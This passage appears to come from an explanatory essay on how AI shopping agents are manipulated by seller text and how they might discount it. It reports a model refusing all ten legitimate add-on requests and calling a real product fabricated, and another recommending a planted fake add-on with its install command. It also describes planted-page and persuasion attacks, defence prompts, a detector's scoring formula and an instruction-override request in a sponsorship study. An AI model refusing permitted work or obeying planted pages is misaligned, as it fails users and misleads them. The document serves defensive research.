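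There is a good argument that lying to the agent should count as lying to the user. A seller who deceives a company's purchasing manager has deceived the company, even if no director ever saw the brochure. The harm is also the same, since the user pays for headphones that do not do what they asked for. But a court would need some idea of what a reasonable agent understands, and Chen and colleagues found that models from different companies respond very differently to the same page.

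While the question is open, an agent should distinguish text that people also read from text that only software receives. A false figure on an ordinary product page can mislead human shoppers, so the seller runs the usual legal risk, and the agent can give the figure as much credit as that risk justifies. If the figure appears only in hidden code, or on a page the shop serves only to agents, the seller may not face that risk. An agent that can compare the two versions has good reason to give the extra text no weight and to question why the seller hid it from people.

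### How sellers respond to a known rule

If AI agents always prefer specific claims, companies have a reason to make more false ones, and marketing advice already encourages them to be specific. Makosiewicz advises companies to drop phrases such as "industry-leading", which AI systems average into noise, and to claim to be the fastest on a particular measure or the best for a particular use. Makosiewicz also recommends always including dates and numbers, with ranges where exact figures are unavailable. This advice makes an honest company's pages more informative, but a dishonest company can follow it with false figures.

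Deceivers can adapt to other rules in the same way. If agents distrust sellers' own pages, sellers can publish rankings that look independent. PPC Land reports that companies already publish lists in which they name themselves the best in their field, and that Google's AI summaries have cited such lists. If agents require three sources to agree, a deceiver can publish three pages. Chen and colleagues point out that deceiving takes less work than checking, because an attacker writes a few easy pages once, while the agent has to check where its sources came from every time someone asks.

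Keeping the rule secret would not help for long, because agents are easy to test. Before creating Morrowen, Burke ran about 8,700 queries asking Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini what to buy, and recorded which brands they named.

Competition pushes sellers to manipulate agents even if they would all prefer to stay honest. As an invented example, suppose two headphone makers each get 40% of an agent's recommendations and other brands get the rest. If only one manipulates its pages, it gets 70% and its competitor gets 10%. If both do, the agent receives so much unreliable text that it recommends each of them only 30% of the time. Each company therefore gains by manipulating, whether its competitor stays honest (70% instead of 40%) or manipulates too (30% instead of 10%). But when both manipulate, each gets 30% instead of the 40% it would have had if both had stayed honest.

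In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr studied attacks on AI search engines and plugins. They found that when competitors all manipulated the model, recommendation rates fell for all of them. Sellers therefore have a common interest in agents that are hard to manipulate, but no single seller gains by being the first to stop.

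A liar can produce specific wording, a confident tone and a second web page as easily as an honest seller can. A rule can still work after it is published if it requires something that costs a liar more than it costs an honest seller, such as a deposit or a guarantee.

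## Which ways of discounting commercial text work?

Researchers have tested changes to the text an agent reads, to its instructions and to the user's request, mostly on small or older models. Removing sales text and giving the agent a firm criterion for choosing have worked more reliably than telling it to be careful.

### Labels, ratings and warnings

In the exploratory part of the tool-listing study, Wang paired a promotional description with a neutral one of the same tool. Some trials added a "Sponsored" label or a star rating. Others added a warning to the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows how each addition changed the promoted tool's share of picks, in percentage points, across three consumer applications.

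| Model | "Sponsored" label | Star rating | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29 | −15 | −12 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3 | −13 | +1 |

The label had a large effect on four of the five models, though most still preferred the promoted tool. The warning had a clear effect only on Claude. This may be because a label marks a particular listing, while a warning about "some tools" doesn't identify which ones.

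Both descriptions were of the same tool, so the user got the same tool whichever one the model picked. The figures therefore show that models can discount a marked source, but not that doing so improves their choices. A label also helps only if someone attaches it, and fewer than one in ten of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tool replies had one.

### Facts in separate fields

Wang's preregistered study of formats did find better choices. Each trial offered one tool that could do the job and one that could not, and the inadequate tool's listing contained praise. When that tool's limit was a number, such as a maximum of three recipients for an email to 120 people, GPT-5.4-nano picked the right tool in 49% of trials with ordinary prose and 88% with structured fields (separate labelled entries for each capability and limit) and no sales text.

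Most of that gain came from weakening the effect of the praise, which had cut nano's correct picks in prose from 84% to 49%. With the limits in fields and the praise still present, nano was right in 75% of trials. Deleting the sales text produced the rest of the gain. For the larger GPT-5.4-mini, fields alone made no measurable difference, while deleting the sales text added 13 points. Fields without sales text also made nano much less sensitive to the order of the listings.

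With fields alone, nano still chose the wrong tool in 30% of trials when the user had a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB. Listing every limit in the same unit might help.

Somebody also has to check what sellers enter in the fields, which Wang did not test. A shop that types "40 hours" into a battery field makes the same claim as before, but the claim may now look more like a measurement. An agent could build its own fields by extracting the specifications from a page before comparing products. Tang and colleagues found that models can do this, but the model has to read the praise in the process, so the benefit may be smaller than when a directory removes the praise first.

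### Defence prompts and excessive suspicion

Chen and colleagues tested a defence prompt in their experiments with planted search results, based on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks. The prompt covered scrutinising sources, checking them against each other and spotting typical patterns of prompt injection. They also tested the default set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The table gives the attack success rate for three models, in percent.

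| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The prompt stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks on MiniMax but only about a fifth of those on Gemini. The OpenClaw set-up helped two models but harmed Gemini, which was fooled by a single page of forged authority in 59% of cases, up from 27%. The researchers did not identify which component was responsible. A developer who moves a defence to a new model therefore has to test it again.

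An agent can also be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend OpenClaw add-ons for ten high-stakes jobs, first with genuine search results and then with three planted pages promoting an invented add-on. With genuine results, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. With the planted pages, Claude again refused all ten, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake add-on every time and gave the command to install it.

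On these ten requests, neither model separated real add-ons from fake ones. Claude turned down both kinds, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted both. Claude would therefore have scored perfectly on a test that used only attacks, and GPT-5.4-mini on one that used only genuine pages.

Claude's false rejections varied with the product and the task. When the researchers changed four of the jobs so that the add-on only read information, for example summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped dismissing OpenClaw, though it still usually gave no useful answer. It also made no false rejections in 11 requests about another agent and ordinary developer tools. These samples are small, but they show that anyone testing a defence should also count the honest products it rejects.

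### Detecting text that argues

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for persuasion instead of falsehood. The system protects a product-ranking model against text that sellers add to their own listings. In one test attack, the text added to the listing for a car engine hose described a shopper's needs, criticised competing hoses by name and ended with a verdict. The hose rose from tenth place to first.

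A language model reads each listing and gives it a score from 0 to 1 on each of five devices:

- authority, such as a stack of certifications and expert endorsements
- social proof, such as "everyone buys"
- scarcity and urgency, such as "only 3 left"
- comparisons that run down competitors
- a narrative that leads the reader step by step to a verdict

An ordinary fact, such as a rating of 4.3 stars from 500 buyers, should score low. The overall score is the weighted average of the five scores or a boost, whichever is larger. The boost applies when the highest of the five, m, is at least 0.65:

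boost = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

The system flags any listing with an overall score of 0.55 or more and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. A listing that scores 0.8 on urgency and zero on everything else gets 0.59 overall, so it is flagged. With 0.7 on urgency, it would get 0.53 and pass. In practice, a single device used forcefully decides the outcome, so the platform can tell the seller what it objects to. Two simpler filters check for garbled strings and for listings that exaggerate their relevance.

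Yu and colleagues tested 1,152 attacks on shop listings and web passages. The system caught 89.6% of the attacks that imitated a chain of reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitated customer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. On a smaller set, the researchers compared the system with two methods that alter every listing.

| | Paraphrase every listing neutrally | Cut every listing to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
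|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked, of 105 | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Extra model calls to rank ten products | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% still matters when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 listings were manipulated, the system would catch about 93 and also flag about 119 honest ones, so most of the sellers it demoted would be innocent. If 1,000 were manipulated, about 90% of the flags would be correct.

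A plain lie can pass because the model's score for a listing doesn't depend on whether its claims are true. When Yu and colleagues had listings rewritten, the system flagged 70% of those with invented expert quotations but fewer than 3% of those with added statistics. A false "40-hour battery" uses none of the five devices and would probably score close to zero. A truthful "only 3 left" could score high, since the rubric lists that phrase as an example of manipulation.

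The results may also overstate how well the system works. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and scored the persuasion, although the larger GPT-4o gave similar scores. Attacks shortened to the length of an honest description succeeded less often, but the system stopped few of those that would otherwise have succeeded. One author is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the system.

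### Asking for a table

Users can change what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, in which the company running the assistant encourages it to favour sponsored airlines. The study tested ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, adding one of four requests of at most thirty tokens to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

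| Added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. In the open models, that rule alone had almost the same effect, so the table may have contributed little to the fall from 46.9% to 1.0%. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule. The rule suits only users who care mainly about price.

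The experiment was about an operator's sponsorship, and the models received correct fares, so it did not test whether a table protects an agent from false claims on web pages. On the headphone page, an agent would copy "40 hours" from the shop's description into a cell, where a false figure looks the same as a true one. The table would need another column showing who supplied each figure and whether anyone else has measured it.

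### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by the authority of their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers, then users. Tool outputs, quoted text and other untrusted content have "No Authority", so a model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated it to them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, under the October 2025 revision a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

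These rules cover whose instructions a model should follow but not whose claims it should believe. OpenAI updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That is closer to the headphone page problem, since a user might ask which case fits "the headphones with the 40-hour battery" and take the shop's figure for granted. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution leaves Claude to judge how sceptical to be of web pages. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of the Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

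### A proposed procedure

Advertising law and Bayes' rule together suggest a procedure for the cases this guidance leaves open, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Identify what the page asserts about the user's requirements, including what its true statements suggest when read together.
2. Give no weight to praise that has no factual content.
3. Ask who would answer for the claim if it were false.
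4. Look for evidence that the seller does not control.
5. Demand more proof as the harm from a mistake rises.
6. Report whatever remains unchecked as the seller's claim.

In the first step, the agent starts from the user's needs because a page can contain dozens of claims that do not affect the choice. The agent checks whether any sentence states the fact it needs, which also guards against pages that mislead without saying anything false.

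In the second step, "no weight" means no weight in judging overall quality, since what a shop chooses to praise can still help the agent decide between two similar pairs. The agent also shouldn't discard a sentence just because it contains a boast, since "Our amazing 40-hour battery" still gives a figure.

In the third step, the agent decides how much the claim should change its belief. It would first check that the product and the shop exist, then look for something the seller stands to lose, such as an established brand, a deposit or an enforceable refund. If the seller has nothing at stake, the agent should give a precise figure little more weight than a boast.

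When weighing outside evidence, the agent should count authors and measurements instead of pages. A tester who has published measurements of many brands over several years is harder to fake than a laboratory whose website mentions only one product, although a patient deceiver could build such a history too.

### How much proof is enough?

The fifth step borrows the six factors that the FTC uses to decide how much proof a seller needs. An agent can use them to decide how much proof it needs before it acts. Two of the factors, the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true, lead to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G what the user gains over the next-best product if it is, and L what the user loses if it is not. Acting on the claim is worthwhile on average when:

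p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (L + G)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 40-hour battery would make these headphones worth $30 more to the user than the next-best pair. If the shop reliably gives refunds, a false claim costs the user perhaps $20 in trouble, so the agent should act on the claim only if the probability that it is true is above 0.40. The 0.53 from the earlier market, where 30% of sellers were beyond the law's reach, is high enough. If there is no refund and a false claim would cost $120, the probability must be above 0.80, and even the 0.77 from the market where every seller fears the law is too low.

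A claim that the headphones prevent hearing loss would have to meet a much higher threshold. If it were worth $500 to the user when true but led to $20,000 of harm when false, because the user relied on it and turned up the volume, the threshold would be 0.98, and a shop's word could hardly ever make the claim that likely.

The agent can use the type of claim and the type of product to help estimate these gains and losses. Losses are usually larger for health claims and expensive purchases. The agent can look for the kind of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable, which would be a bench test for a claim about a battery and a study of wearers for a claim about hearing.

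An agent needs to use the remaining factor, the cost of developing proof, differently from a regulator. A high cost can be a reason for a regulator to ask less of a seller. It is also a reason for an agent to stop looking for proof, but it does not make the claim any more likely to be true.

Checking a claim is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's choice. With the same figures and no refund, the agent would not buy the headphones. A test that showed whether the battery is good would let the agent buy them in the 53% of cases where it is, a gain of about $16 on average. With a refund, the agent would buy anyway, and the test would save $20 in the other 47% of cases, or about $9 on average. Either amount probably justifies a short search.

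### The headphone page again

The user wants headphones that cost less than $150 and run for at least 30 hours. The table shows how the procedure would treat the five lines on the page.

| Line | Where the agent would look | Effect on the choice | What the agent would tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the most immersive sound you will ever hear" | Nowhere | None, except perhaps in a tie if the user cares about sound | Nothing |
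| "40-hour battery" | Independent battery tests | Could decide it | The tested figure, or the shop's figure marked as the shop's |
| "recommended by audio experts" | Reviews by named testers | None unless the agent finds one | The named review, if there is one |
| "chosen by over 100,000 customers" | Reviews at other shops | Very little | Nothing, unless the user asks about popularity |
| "only a few left" | The shop's basket, other shops | None on quality | That the shop reports low stock, if the user wants this pair |

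The agent would spend nearly all of its effort on the battery line. It would first note that the page does not give the test conditions. The user asked for only 30 hours, so the headphones would still qualify if the shop had overstated the 40-hour figure by a quarter, but not if the battery lasted 40 hours only with noise cancellation off and 25 in normal use.

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.53 that the battery meets the user's need, then finds a reviewer who measured 33 hours with noise cancellation on. Suppose also that such reviewers report at least 30 hours for 95% of batteries that meet the need and 5% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 19, which raises the belief to about 0.95, and that is enough even without a refund.

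If the agent finds no test but the shop's refunds are dependable, it could recommend the headphones and tell the user that the 40-hour battery life is the shop's figure, that it found no independent test, and that the user should try the battery before the return period ends. If the refunds aren't dependable, the agent should prefer a similar pair with a tested battery and mention the first pair as an alternative.

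The expert line does not include the name of anyone who could confirm it, and even if it is true, it does not answer the user's question about the battery. The customer count does not answer it either, since a hundred thousand people may have bought the headphones for their colour.

The stock warning could do harm if it made the agent skip the battery check. If the pair sells out while the agent searches, the user probably loses little, because other headphones meet both conditions. For a rare item with no substitute, the agent could put one in the basket or ask the user before it continues.

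The last step matters because an agent's summary can make a claim look better supported than it is. A user who reads "battery life: 40 hours" in an agent's answer may assume that the agent confirmed it. Attributing the claim to the seller also avoids relying on the agent's confidence, which Chen and colleagues found to be a poor guide after a successful deception. None of the studies described here measured whether users take notice of such attributions.

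### Time, and honest newcomers

Checking every claim would make an agent slow. If it compared eight pairs of headphones with five claims each, and each search took ten seconds, the searches would take almost seven minutes. Checking only the battery claims of the two best candidates would take 20 seconds.

With this shortcut, an agent that builds its shortlist from sellers' own figures will favour sellers who exaggerate, so they will be more common on the shortlist than in the full results. The agent therefore has to check the shortlisted sellers even when most sellers in the market are honest, and go back to the list when one fails. For a $10 cable, checking is hardly worth the trouble, and a refund may be enough protection.

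The procedure also disadvantages honest new sellers. Suppose 100 new companies each advertise a 40-hour battery, 30 of them truthfully, and no reviewer has tested any of their products. An agent that requires an independent test rejects all 100, including the 30 honest ones, but accepts an established brand with the same battery because reviewers routinely test its products. Models may already favour well-known brands, as they did in Chu and Hou's skincare experiment.

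New sellers need a way to be believed before they have a reputation. A company could pay a recognised laboratory to test its battery and publish the result on the laboratory's own site. It could also sell through a marketplace that guarantees refunds, or let the marketplace hold part of the price until the return period ends. The hold would cost a dishonest seller more than an honest one if buyers notice that the battery falls short of the claim and complain.

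Agents can reduce the harm by showing an unproven product next to a proven one instead of leaving it out, so that users willing to take a chance can buy it. This works less well when the agent buys without asking. A new company that cannot afford a test or a deposit would then lose the sale even if its headphones were the best available, and the user would never learn they existed.
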